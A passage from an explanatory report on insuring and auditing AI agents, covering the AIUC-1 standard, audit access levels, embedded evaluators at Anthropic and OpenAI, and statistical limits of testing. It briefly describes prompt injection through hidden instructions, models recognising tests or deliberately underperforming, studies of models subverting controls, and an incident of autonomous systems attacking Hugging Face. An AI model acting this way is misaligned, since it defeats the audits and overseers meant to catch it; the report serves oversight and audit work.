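Limebear, in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, counts 51 requirements in the standard and 130 controls beneath them, half of them mandatory and half optional. (Limebear writes for ElevenLabs, a voice AI company that holds the certificate and helps write the voice requirements.) Each requirement states an aim, and its controls list the measures and evidence that satisfy it. LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists 49 controls for the January 2026 version, but it is probably counting what Limebear calls requirements.

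The requirements fall into six categories:

- Data and privacy covers leaks of personal data, credentials and trade secrets, including leaks from one customer to another.
- Security covers attacks on the agent, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read.
- Safety covers harmful or biased outputs, and when a human must review them.
- Reliability has only four requirements. Two prescribe safeguards, against hallucinations and against unsafe use of connected software, and the other two require outside tests of those safeguards.
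- Accountability covers plans for failures, records of what the agent did, checks on suppliers, and telling users that they are dealing with an AI.
- Society covers misuse of the agent for cyberattacks or to cause a catastrophe.

The requirements depend on what the agent can do. For example, a voice agent has to meet rules about voice generation that don't apply to a text chatbot. AIUC or its accredited auditors repeat the technical tests every quarter and the full audit every year. AIUC may also revise the standard each quarter as new kinds of attack appear.

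In 2026 AIUC extended the standard to coding agents, which write software on request. The argument for this is that a person usually reads a chatbot's answer before acting on it, whereas a coding agent's output runs. Lovable, whose agent builds whole applications from a conversation, says these agents produce database designs and live applications that handle real users' data, so a flaw in the code exposes those users immediately. Lovable's white paper on the extension calls it the first certification built for coding agents, and the company scheduled its own audit for summer 2026.

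The general requirements fit coding agents poorly. C006, quoted in myctrl.tools' *Prevent output vulnerabilities*, is mandatory for every kind of agent and requires vendors to clean up outputs before users see them, for example by stripping out malicious content and blocking unsafe links. That would protect someone reading a chatbot's reply in a web browser, but it would do little about an application that works as intended while leaving its customer database open to anyone. That failure is far more expensive, and probably only a test of the finished application would find it. An insurer of a coding agent should therefore check that the certificate covers code generation, and that someone tested the software the agent builds as well as the agent.

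Bregkou's comparison found that the spring 2026 version of AIUC-1 lacked seven AI-specific controls, including rehearsals of the response to an AI incident and a prescribed, dedicated defence against prompt injection. The standard does require outside tests of resistance to attack. The Cloud Security Alliance, which contributes to AIUC-1 and lists its certificates, is a critic sympathetic to the standard.

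### Underwriters Laboratories

Supporters of insurer-backed standards most often cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL) as a precedent. Property insurers founded UL in 1894 to deal with electrical fires, and products that passed its tests carried its mark. Insurers no longer fund it, but it still tests and certifies products.

No law required manufacturers to obtain the mark. According to Trout and colleagues, it spread because insurers treated it as a test of whether they could cover a product, and because retailers and wholesale buyers wanted it too. The mark gained legal force later, through model electrical codes drafted by the National Fire Protection Association, another non-profit that insurers had formed. The codes required items such as sprinklers to be certified by an approved body such as UL. Once public authorities adopted the codes, builders who used uncertified parts were breaking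 the rules.

The arc-fault circuit interrupter, a device that cuts the power when it detects dangerous sparking in a circuit, went through the whole sequence. UL investigated the technology in 1995 and published a standard for it in late 1996, and the US electrical code began requiring the device in 1999. Engineers at the Consumer Product Safety Commission estimated that the devices could prevent at least half of electrical fires. Home fires involving electrical failure fell 27%, from more than 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. This drop is consistent with the standard having saved lives, but wiring and appliances also changed in other ways over that period, so the figures can't isolate the standard's effect.

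The circuit interrupter went from investigation to legal requirement in four years, which is quick for a building code but very slow for AI. Trout and colleagues admit that the analogy is imperfect, mainly because of speed. They cite estimates that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, it would double 12 times in four years and 15 times between editions of a standard revised every five years. With quarterly revisions, it would double less than once between editions.

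AI agents also differ from the products UL tested in ways that faster revision of the standard would not fix. A kettle that passes UL's tests is the same kettle ten years later, and the factory makes a million copies of it. But the vendor of an AI agent can replace the underlying model overnight, and customers connect the agent to software the auditor never saw. Attackers also look for ways around AI safeguards. The insurers who paid for UL were already paying for fires, so they could learn from their own claims which equipment was dangerous, whereas AI insurers have few claims to learn from. UL's history is good evidence that a private standard can spread without a law behind it, but much weaker evidence that anyone can keep a standard for AI agents tied to what causes losses.

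### How the choice goes wrong

Age is the easiest fault to detect in a standard. NIST published its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* in 2023 and says in a notice that it is revising the framework. But a new edition need not reflect new risks. In July 2025 the White House ordered revisions that included removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, a change unrelated to how AI systems fail. Insurers can get a better check than the date by taking the past year's known incidents and claims and looking for the requirement that would have prevented each one. If many have no match, the standard is out of date.

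Companies can also lag behind a standard that its publisher keeps current. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for ElevenLabs* (2025) shows that ElevenLabs renewed its self-assessment in September 2026 using version 1.0.2 of the questionnaire, two months after version 1.1 of the controls came out. The problem is worse with AIUC-1, which is revised quarterly, because a one-year insurance policy can span four or five versions. The policy has to state which version the company must meet and how long the company has to adapt to the next one.

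Some standards are current but easy to satisfy on paper. For C006, the typical evidence is a screenshot of code or settings, which shows that somebody wrote the safeguard but not that it runs on every output. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, warns that documents alone can satisfy requirements in the safety and society categories. He adds that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor chooses which of its agents to certify, with which tools and data. A vendor could certify only its lowest-risk agent and display the badge beside all its agents.

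An insurer can check for paper compliance by testing a sample of certified products itself. If they fail about as often as uncertified ones, the certificate is worthless. A high pass rate is weaker evidence of paper compliance, because AIUC-1 applicants fix the gaps found in a first assessment before the formal tests begin, and they may have fixed them well. Low effort is ambiguous too, because the platform a product runs on may already meet many of the requirements. Limebear reports that Immobiliare.it, an Italian property website, certified a voice agent in four weeks with under two hours of engineering work to set up the tests. The agent runs on ElevenLabs' platform, which Limebear says can meet up to 75% of the requirements in advance.

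It is much harder to find out whether meeting a standard reduces losses. An insurer can compare claims from companies that meet it with claims from those that don't, but this takes a large sample. Suppose 2% of uncertified companies make a claim each year, and certification halves that to 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical confidence, the insurer would need to follow about 2,300 companies in each group for a year. AIUC-1 would change several times in that year. Careful companies may also be more likely to seek certification, in which case certified companies would have fewer claims even if the standard did nothing. An insurer can learn sooner by checking whether policyholders with worse test scores go on to have more incidents, including small ones that never become claims.

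A standard may also track insured losses well and still neglect harm that no policy pays for. Trout and colleagues think insurers have balanced incentives because clients resist pointless burdens, while liability cover makes the insurer pay for harm to outsiders, but they concede that this depends on how well liability law works. AIUC-1 does include a requirement on catastrophic misuse, which goes beyond what its insurance could pay for, but that requirement is in one of the categories where Zeltser says documents can be enough evidence. Weak evidence there could reflect an insurer's priorities or the difficulty of testing for a catastrophe. One way to look for this bias is to list the harms that the policy excludes or that exceed its limit, and count how many are addressed by a mandatory requirement backed by an outside test.

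## Getting access to information outsiders cannot see

An auditor needs evidence to check a company against any of these standards, and the company holds most of it. An insurer can ask for anything from a completed questionnaire to access to the model.

### Why applicants tell insurers more than the public

A company that applies for insurance answers the insurer's questions mainly because it wants the policy. British law also requires a business to disclose every important circumstance that it knows or ought to know about the risk, and a US insurer can often cancel a policy over a false answer. A confidentiality agreement usually limits who else sees the answers, so a vendor can describe its AI agent's worst failures without revealing them to competitors or hackers. However, a broker may send the same application to several insurers, and their reinsurers may want to read it too.

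Such exchanges are ordinary business. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that companies already share secrets on controlled terms with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security firms they pay to attack their systems. They propose giving independent auditors similar access to frontier developers. (Two of the authors work at AIUC, and others work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which carry out assessments of this kind.)

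An insurer may also charge more to an applicant that withholds information. In the earlier example, an insurer that couldn't tell careful vendors from careless ones charged everyone $300,000. If the careful vendors open their test logs, the insurer can offer them a price near their expected loss of $100,000. It will then suspect that vendors that keep their logs closed are careless, and charge them close to $500,000. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend that auditors draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason. The pressure to disclose disappears if the insurer can't check that the logs are genuine, or if another insurer still offers $300,000 without asking for them.

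### What an underwriter of AI agents asks for

Trout and colleagues advise insurers to ask about a system's safeguards and about how well the applicant understands and governs AI. They also want insurers to run or require performance tests, red teaming and, where it applies, chaos testing, in which engineers deliberately break parts of a system to see how the rest copes. For an agent that pays a company's invoices, an underwriter might ask about:

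- Autonomy: which payments the agent can make without a person's approval, and how long it works between checks.
- Permissions: which bank accounts, databases and software the agent can reach, and whether it can give itself more access.
- Oversight: how many payments each human reviewer handles in an hour, and how often they reject one. A reviewer who approves 400 an hour and never rejects any provides little protection.
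- Test logs: the complete results, including failed runs, and the version of the agent that produced them.
- Near misses: for example, a payment to the wrong supplier that someone recalled before it cleared.
- Responsibility: who can shut the agent down, and whether the vendor, the customer or the model's developer pays for a mistake under their contracts.

Near misses are especially useful to AI insurers because they have so few claims to learn from. A vendor with no claims may have a safe agent or may have been lucky, and a list of near misses helps an underwriter tell which. Near misses are also what a vendor has most reason to underreport. An underwriter might therefore be more suspicious of a busy agent with no recorded near misses than of one with a dozen, since the vendor of the first may not be looking for them.

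Insurers have no standard application form for AI. Trout and colleagues want the industry bodies ACORD and the Lloyd's Market Association to write one. Until one exists, insurers may word the same question differently, which makes the answers hard to compare or combine.

### From a questionnaire to the model's internals

The cheapest form of access is a questionnaire, which costs the insurer very little and takes the applicant perhaps a few hours. It can show what the agent does, who uses it and whether the company claims to have basic safeguards, and it gives the insurer a signed record of those claims. But it leaves out anything that the person filling it in doesn't know or chooses not to mention.

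Cyber insurers have relied heavily on questionnaires, with discouraging results. In 2019, Sasha Romanosky and colleagues analyzed the policies and forms that US cyber insurers had filed with state regulators. They found that the questionnaires focused on the amount and type of data an applicant held and paid little attention to its technical systems. Applicants can also give wrong answers to detailed questions. In 2022, the insurer Travelers alleged in court that International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, had wrongly stated that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, across its systems. Travelers said it learned after a ransomware attack that the company used it only for its firewall. The case shows that an insurer may not discover a false answer until after an attack, though one lawsuit can't show how common false answers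 are.

Underwriters may be too trusting about AI as well. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one in five businesses reported having a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The two surveys had different respondents and questions, so the gap between their results is only suggestive.

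An outside scan does not depend on the applicant's honesty. An insurer can search the internet for the applicant's exposed servers and outdated software, and it can question the applicant's public chatbot as any customer would. Scans are cheap enough to repeat every month, but they miss anything behind a login, including internal agents, which often have the widest permissions.

Documents and incident logs show what the company did, at least where it kept records. Reading them takes experts days or weeks, and the applicant may first have to remove its customers' personal data. But they can give an underwriter a much better idea of how close a company is to a limit it has set itself. In August 2026, Anthropic's public risk report stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version that METR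 read, which gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models were low, but concluded that the company had plausibly crossed its own early warning threshold. The public sentence may have been accurate, but an underwriter would want to know how narrow the margin was.

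A company can choose which documents to show, and its engineers may not follow the official procedure. Interviews help auditors learn what the documents leave out. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots". For example, an auditor could ask the engineer on call when anyone last rehearsed shutting the agent down. Interviews take senior staff's time and require an interviewer who can recognise an evasive answer. They reveal less if managers choose who takes part or if employees fear for their jobs.

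With query access, also called black-box access, an auditor sends inputs to the system and studies the outputs without seeing how the system produces them. This can expose dangerous abilities and badly designed safeguards, and it mainly requires computing power and testers' time. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. A tester who finds no failures can't tell whether the model is safe or the tests missed a problem. Access to the model's internals lets auditors search for failures more systematically, and information about its training helps explain them.

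Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) objects that some of the most serious dangers may arise while a company is using a model internally, and that many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. It adds that a model may recognise that it is being tested, which makes its good behaviour less informative. Apollo Research argues that final tests could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

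The deepest technical access is to the model's internals. An auditor can examine the weights (the numbers that training produces) and the calculations behind each answer, or retrain the model to find out what it could do without its safeguards. Such access can help expose a model that deliberately underperforms in tests, but it requires scarce specialists. It also requires strict security, because a thief who copied the weights could run the model without the developer's protections. Brundage and colleagues describe trials of protected hardware that lets an evaluator run tests without either side seeing the other's secrets. The trials involved Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute and, as of January 2026, had covered only small systems that weren't in commercial use. Even complete access to a model would not show an auditor whether staff respond to the alarms it sets off.

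Most vendors of AI agents could not give an insurer this access, because they rent their models. Trout and colleagues report that over 80% of deployments depend on three model providers, and suggest that insurers work with those providers to track how policyholders use AI and whether their controls are working. This is promising because an applicant can't edit a provider's records as easily as its own. But a provider has little reason to tell an insurer when its own model is at fault, and its customers would have to accept the monitoring.

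### How much confidence an audit can give

Brundage and colleagues sort audits of frontier developers into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The levels combine the kinds of access described above, and the auditor takes less on trust at each higher level.

| Level | Time and estimated cost | What the auditor can use | What the auditor may still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions, with some safeguards switched off; selected documents; a few interviews | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
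| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some access to internals; incident and decision records; interviews across departments | Problems in systems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | All models and training data, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Extremely sophisticated deception, tampered monitoring or hardware |
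| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | New methods of evasion, unknown flaws in the cryptography |

The paper attaches "very high uncertainty" to these cost figures. In January 2026 it described AAL-1 as achievable and projected that AAL-2 would be by mid-year. AAL-3 looked very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. The paper recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

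For an insurer, the important boundary is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. Audits at the first two levels can catch mistakes and sloppy work, but they are less likely to catch a company trying to deceive the auditor. The riskiest applicants have the most to gain from deception, so an insurer that relies on an AAL-1 audit could still face adverse selection.

An audit's findings can also be accurate for the system examined but not for the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. A developer may have a well-protected public model and a riskier internal one with fewer restrictions. Its staff may change a filter or connect a new tool after the audit, or combine two safe components in an unsafe way. It may defend its public product well but leave the model's weights easy to steal. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company. A cheaper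 option for an insurer is to cover only the systems the auditor examined. A policy might cover a named agent with a particular set of tools and require the vendor to report any change. Losses from everything else would then be uninsured, and the insurer would have no reason to look for their causes.

These costs also limit how deeply an insurer can examine an applicant. The start-up in the earlier example paid a premium of $250,000, less than the cheapest AAL-1 audit costs. A frontier developer that bought $300 million of cover at 3% would pay a $9 million premium, a ninth of which would go to a $1 million AAL-2 audit. An audit of a single agent should cost less than one of a frontier developer, and several insurers could share an audit. Still, most applicants will probably get a shallow examination unless they pay for a deeper one themselves, perhaps because they also want a certificate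 to show customers.

### How fear of lawsuits keeps findings out of writing

If a vendor records a fault in its agent, that record can become evidence against it. In a US lawsuit, the plaintiff can demand relevant documents from the vendor, a process known as discovery. A test report showing that an agent ignored its spending limit in 3% of trials would help the plaintiff argue that the vendor knew of the danger and sold the agent anyway. A vendor that never ran the test would have no such report to hand over.

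Legal privilege partly solves this problem. It protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice, and US courts also partly protect material that lawyers commission to prepare for a lawsuit. Companies therefore have a reason to put lawyers in charge of technical investigations.

After a cyberattack, a cyber insurer often brings in a lawyer for the policyholder, and the lawyer hires the technical investigators. Schwarcz and Wolff found that these lawyers kept damaging findings out of written reports. In related research with Daniel Woods, they found that some lawyers told investigators not to recommend security improvements and often refused to give insurers any written account of the attack. The lawyers had reason to be cautious, since in 2020 a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to give a consultant's report on its data breach to the people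 suing it.

As a result, insurers may pay for an investigation and never get the findings they need to set prices or improve their requirements. But an insurer also has a reason to accept this, because it pays when its client loses in court, and a frank report can increase the claim. The benefit of the report comes later and is spread over many policyholders, some of whom may buy from competitors. Trout acknowledges that critics accuse insurers of encouraging policyholders to avoid liability by ticking boxes and hiding information.

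The same fear can make a vendor withhold information when it applies for cover. A confidentiality agreement with an insurer does not stop a court from ordering disclosure, and showing a lawyer's report to an outsider can forfeit the privilege. Suppose sharing a complete test log would cut a vendor's premium by $200,000. If its lawyers see a 1% chance that the log will come out in a lawsuit and add $30 million to an award beyond the policy's limit, the expected cost of sharing it is $300,000, and they will advise against it. They might offer a spoken briefing, or let the underwriter read the log on a screen without taking a copy. Either is better than nothing, but leaves the insurer with little evidence if the two sides later dispute what the vendor disclosed.

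Brundage and colleagues recommend "safe harbors", or limited legal protection, for good-faith safety research and auditing if auditors follow established practice. Protection that also kept audit findings out of court would encourage companies to be candid. But it would also take evidence away from people the AI had injured, which would weaken the liability that makes companies want insurance. Brundage and colleagues also warn against leaving a liability gap.

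### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outsiders have had their deepest access to frontier developers through arrangements that did not involve insurance. In October 2026, Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the company gave the six evaluators equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their conclusions but can require them to remove certain sensitive material.

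Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on them. Readers therefore know what METR concluded and that important evidence is missing, but they can't check the reasoning.

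OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Von Arx told NPR that only two seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no established standards for embedded assessments yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

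Apollo Research has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can't publish important information from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the evaluators can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, the evaluators can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits their conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain its working conditions an essential part of the deal. Apollo Research has already used the right to say that OpenAI narrowed the pilot, as EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI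 Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December. Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent a definite finding.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, will see selected tests, safety documents and the models' written reasoning, but Transluce states that this access is not comparable to an employee's. The access includes at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, though Transluce can't publish results about such models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, and it will publish a list of what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused.

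On the assurance scale, Transluce's pilot is closer to AAL-1 than AAL-2, despite some unusually deep access. Apollo Research's pilot is long enough for AAL-2, but the restrictions on whom it can interview may keep it below that level. METR's position at Anthropic looks the strongest of the three. Before it began, though, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic would be able to revoke any authority METR had. Gyges also objected that METR had close social ties to Anthropic's employees and too few staff.

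An insurer could add a financial consequence. METR's doubts about the early warning threshold might embarrass Anthropic, but METR cannot charge the company for crossing it. An insurer with the same evidence could raise the premium, demand new safeguards or decline to renew the policy. It could also respond to a refusal of access, for example by charging more for each important request the developer turned down. The developer could still refuse all access, but it would have to give up the cover, which may matter little to Anthropic or OpenAI.

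An insurer has no duty to tell the public what it finds. If it discovers a dangerous flaw and refuses coverage, it will usually keep the reason private, and the confidentiality agreement may require it to. The vendor can keep selling the product to customers who never learn that it applied for coverage. Cotra (2026), writing from inside METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, not only their verdicts. Competing developers could then copy each other's safety methods, independent scientists could join the debate over standards, and readers could judge whether the investigators had done good work. An insurer's private file provides none of these benefits, and the insurer may regard the file as an advantage over its competitors.

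An insurer could require developers to publish some of their audit findings as a condition of cover. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary or redacted version of each audit and giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. The insurer could also ask to read the unredacted reports of evaluators already working inside the company, so that the same investigation could be used to inform the public and price the policy. The developer would have to agree, and its lawyers might object that every additional reader makes it easier for a plaintiff to obtain the report.

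## Testing whether the standard is met

An auditor with access to a company's records and systems still has to work out whether the company meets the standard. The best-documented procedure for AI agents is the one for AIUC-1, which Limebear says typically takes four to eight weeks. In a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, Kvist agreed that the yearly price runs from five figures to six, depending on the product. (The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, has invested in AIUC.)

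To see how the procedure works, suppose an online shop wants insurance for an agent that answers customers' messages and issues refunds.

### Scope, documents and controls

The auditor begins by writing down exactly what the audit covers. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board (an international body that monitors the financial system), lists details to record, including the model's version, its instructions and safety filters, the documents it consults, the software it can operate, its permissions, and the points where a person must approve an action. The auditor should also record what the agent has authority to do. For example, the shop's agent might have authority to refund up to $200 per order, and only to customers in the United States.

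This precision matters because the same model can behave differently with other instructions or tools. AIUC argues that testing the underlying model alone can't establish whether a company has its agent under control. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* warns customers that if a report describes its scope only as "the agent", the certificate usually won't cover what they use. A company with several agents also has to choose which to submit. In *What is AIUC-1* (2026), Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC accredited, advises starting with the riskiest.

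Next, AIUC's staff compare the shop's policies, incident plans and technical documents with the standard, line by line, and list the gaps, which the shop fills before formal testing starts. This stage is cheap and quickly shows whether the shop lacks a plan or a responsible manager, but a written refund policy does not show that the agent follows it.

The auditor checks that each safeguard exists and works. Sensiba, an audit firm with provisional AIUC-1 accreditation, says the auditor must review the live system's code, settings and logs. The settings might show a $200 cap on refunds while the logs show the agent paid out $350 last week. In that case the cap doesn't work, or someone added it just before the audit.

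AIUC recommends records that an auditor can verify, such as the customer's message, the documents the agent retrieved, each payment instruction and its result, and any human approval. Asking the agent why it paid the $350, or reading the reasoning it wrote down as it worked, would be easier, but AIUC advises against treating such reasoning as reliable evidence because it may not match the steps the model took.

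### Four kinds of test

Trout and colleagues distinguish four kinds of test. For the shop's agent, they might look like this:

| Test | What the tester does | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Gives the agent a standard set of questions that other systems have also answered | How it compares with other systems and with its own earlier versions |
| Performance test | Sends it refund requests like those the shop receives | How often it makes mistakes in ordinary use |
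| Red teaming | Poses as a fraudster, or hides instructions in an order note | How the agent holds up under attack, and how bad a failure can get |
| Fault injection, or chaos testing | Corrupts an order record or cuts off the payment system halfway through a refund | Whether the rest of the system contains the fault |

An insurer most wants to know how often the agent will fail and how much each failure will cost. Performance tests help estimate the failure rate. If the agent wrongly grants 12 of 4,000 realistic requests, the shop can expect about three such mistakes per thousand requests. Red teaming helps estimate the cost, because testers look for the largest refund or the most sensitive record they can extract. But a red team's success rate doesn't predict how often the shop will lose money, because most customers aren't trying to cheat.

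Trout and colleagues call benchmarks "blunt instruments", useful for comparing systems and spotting trends but less useful for pricing coverage for a particular agent. Fault injection is most useful when several agents pass work to one another. A tester can corrupt one agent's output and see whether the next agent detects the error or acts on it.

Test length also matters. According to Trout and colleagues, a model that refuses an improper request at first will often weaken by the tenth message, so an audit that uses only single messages could miss failures that a persistent customer would find in a few minutes.

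### Repair, retest and decision

The testers report each failure, with its severity and the steps to reproduce it, and the company gets time to fix the problems. Kvist says first-round failure rates can reach 25% for certain kinds of attack, and that AIUC often sees them drop by 90% after the company adds safeguards. That would cut a 25% failure rate to 2.5%. Kvist gave no data to support these figures. They are plausible for young companies that started with few safeguards, but they come from the firm that sells the audit.

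The testers then check the repairs by repeating the attacks that worked, and they should add new ones. Kvist says there is no neat rule for when to stop testing. The decision depends on the cost of another round and on how much assurance customers will pay for.

For AIUC-1, an accredited outside auditor assesses the safeguards, while AIUC runs the technical tests, reviews the results and issues the certificate, which creates a potential conflict of interest. AIUC's submission suggests that companies record whether a system has full or conditional approval, which faults remain unresolved, and which changes would require a new assessment. For example, the shop's agent might pass on the condition that a person approves refunds above $100 until the shop fixes a particular fault.

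An insurer still has to decide whether to cover an agent that passes the test. Trout and colleagues point out that a certified agent trading securities for a brokerage poses very different risks from one summarising documents inside a law firm, even if both use the same model and safeguards.

### ElevenLabs: 5,835 tests and a policy

The voice AI company ElevenLabs, for example, obtained insurance through an audit. In February 2026, it announced that its agents had undergone 5,835 technical tests across 14 risk categories and earned the AIUC-1 certificate. The company said it then became the first with an AIUC-1-backed policy covering voice agents. AIUC models its test scenarios on documented failures, including false answers and prompt injection. ElevenLabs said the tests confirmed its agents' "robustness for enterprise deployment".

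The number of tests means little without the results. ElevenLabs' announcement did not include how many tests the agents failed in the first or last round, or what pass mark they had to reach. It also left out the insurer's name and the policy's limit and exclusions. GRC Engineer's *AIUC-1* (2026), a podcast episode with AIUC's co-founder Dattani, links the standard to insurance through Lloyd's of London, but that doesn't establish who insures ElevenLabs.

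The failure rates probably exist in a private report. Limebear writes that AIUC-1 audits produce pass and fail rates for each category of risk, and Dattani says large companies ask vendors for these reports before buying. A bank considering ElevenLabs' agents may be able to see the figures, but a member of the public who talks to one of those agents can't. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Audit Cards* that even technically rigorous evaluations can offer little insight if the results are released selectively.

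It is also unclear how well the tests represent the agents in use. ElevenLabs' platform runs over three million agents, for work including sales, scheduling and customer support. In its own submission, AIUC cautions that a provider's certificate does not show that a particular use of the provider's product is properly set up. A customer can have its own agent certified, as Immobiliare.it did, and Kvist says AIUC is experimenting with certifying individual deployments.

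The case shows that an insurer accepted this kind of testing as a basis for coverage. It doesn't show whether a worse result would have raised the price or prevented the sale.

### What 5,000 tests without a failure would prove

Suppose the shop's refund agent passes all 5,000 tests and handles 2 million conversations a year. These figures are illustrative and are not ElevenLabs' results.

If the agent fails in a fraction *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing no failures in 5,000 independent tests is (1 − *p*)^5,000. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/5,000, or 0.06%. If no test fails, the insurer can be fairly confident that the agent fails in no more than 0.06% of conversations. Statisticians call the general version the rule of three, which says that after *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*.

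A rate of 0.06% over 2 million conversations, however, means 1,200 failures a year. The real number may be much lower, even zero, but the tests can't rule out 1,200. The shop would need about 600,000 tests without a failure to bring the upper bound down to ten failures a year.

The bound is also weaker for any single type of failure. If testers spread 5,835 tests evenly over 14 categories, each category would get about 417. A perfect score on 417 tests gives an upper bound of about 0.7%, twelve times as high as 0.06%.

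All of this assumes the tests are a random sample of the conversations the agent will have. Suppose 1% of the shop's conversations are about gift cards bought abroad, and the testers never thought to include any. The agent could get every one of them wrong, which would be 20,000 failures a year, and still have a perfect test score. The tests may also be less independent than they look. If the testers wrote 50 scenarios and reworded each one 100 times, and the agent handles every version of a scenario the same way, they have in effect run only 50 tests. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 6%.

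Simulated attacks are designed to differ from ordinary use, so applying the bound to them can mislead in either direction. If only one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, the agent faces 2,000 attacks a year, and at a 0.06% failure rate about one would succeed. But attackers don't choose their messages at random. Once someone finds a message that produces a refund, others will copy it, and the shop could face thousands of identical attacks in a day.

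### How Munich Re and Armilla assess AI systems

Munich Re, which insured its first AI model in 2018, reduces the sampling problem by insuring well-defined tasks. According to Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*, its staff first examine how the developer built the model and keeps it up to date, looking for problems such as unrepresentative training data. They then use the model's past performance to estimate how likely it is to fall short in future. Slides on the website of the Casualty Actuarial Society (2023), apparently Munich Re's, add that the reviewers look at stress tests and at how performance varies over time and between subsets of the data. A fraud detector that catches 99% of fraud overall might catch only 80% of it in new accounts, so its overall rate would fall if the bank opened many of them.

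This method suits a fraud detector because the bank eventually learns which transactions were fraudulent. If the detector has already processed a million real transactions, Munich Re has something close to the random sample that the calculation above requires, as long as future fraud resembles past fraud.

Generative AI is harder to assess, because a question can have many acceptable answers and users can ask about almost anything. To narrow the problem, *Insuring Generative AI*, a Munich Re white paper written when GPT-4 was still recent, proposes requiring the developer to tie the evaluation to one task, limit the topics and format of the questions, and define in advance what counts as a false answer. The tests should then cover every kind of permitted question, or at least a representative sample. For privacy, Munich Re suggests simulating a large number of attacks and using their success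 rate to estimate how often losses will occur. For the reasons given above, that estimate is only as good as the simulated attacks.

Armilla also starts from the individual system. According to its *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance*, underwriters price each policy using the company's own risk data and a technical review of the system. Coverage is limited to $5 million per model and $25 million per policyholder. The policy can also set a performance measure. In one of Armilla's hypothetical cases, an AI purchasing agent falls below the agreed accuracy for orders, and the policy pays the claims of clients whose orders went to the wrong suppliers.

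Dawson and Wahl (2026) explain in *The Next Guardrail for AI Is the Insurance Market*, published on Armilla's own website, that Armilla combines performance measurements with evidence about safeguards and management, including outside certification. Armilla's *Assess Risk* lists red teaming among its methods. According to an older Armilla announcement, an assessment took just a few hours. An AIUC-1 audit takes weeks, but it also includes repairs and a review of the audited company's policies.

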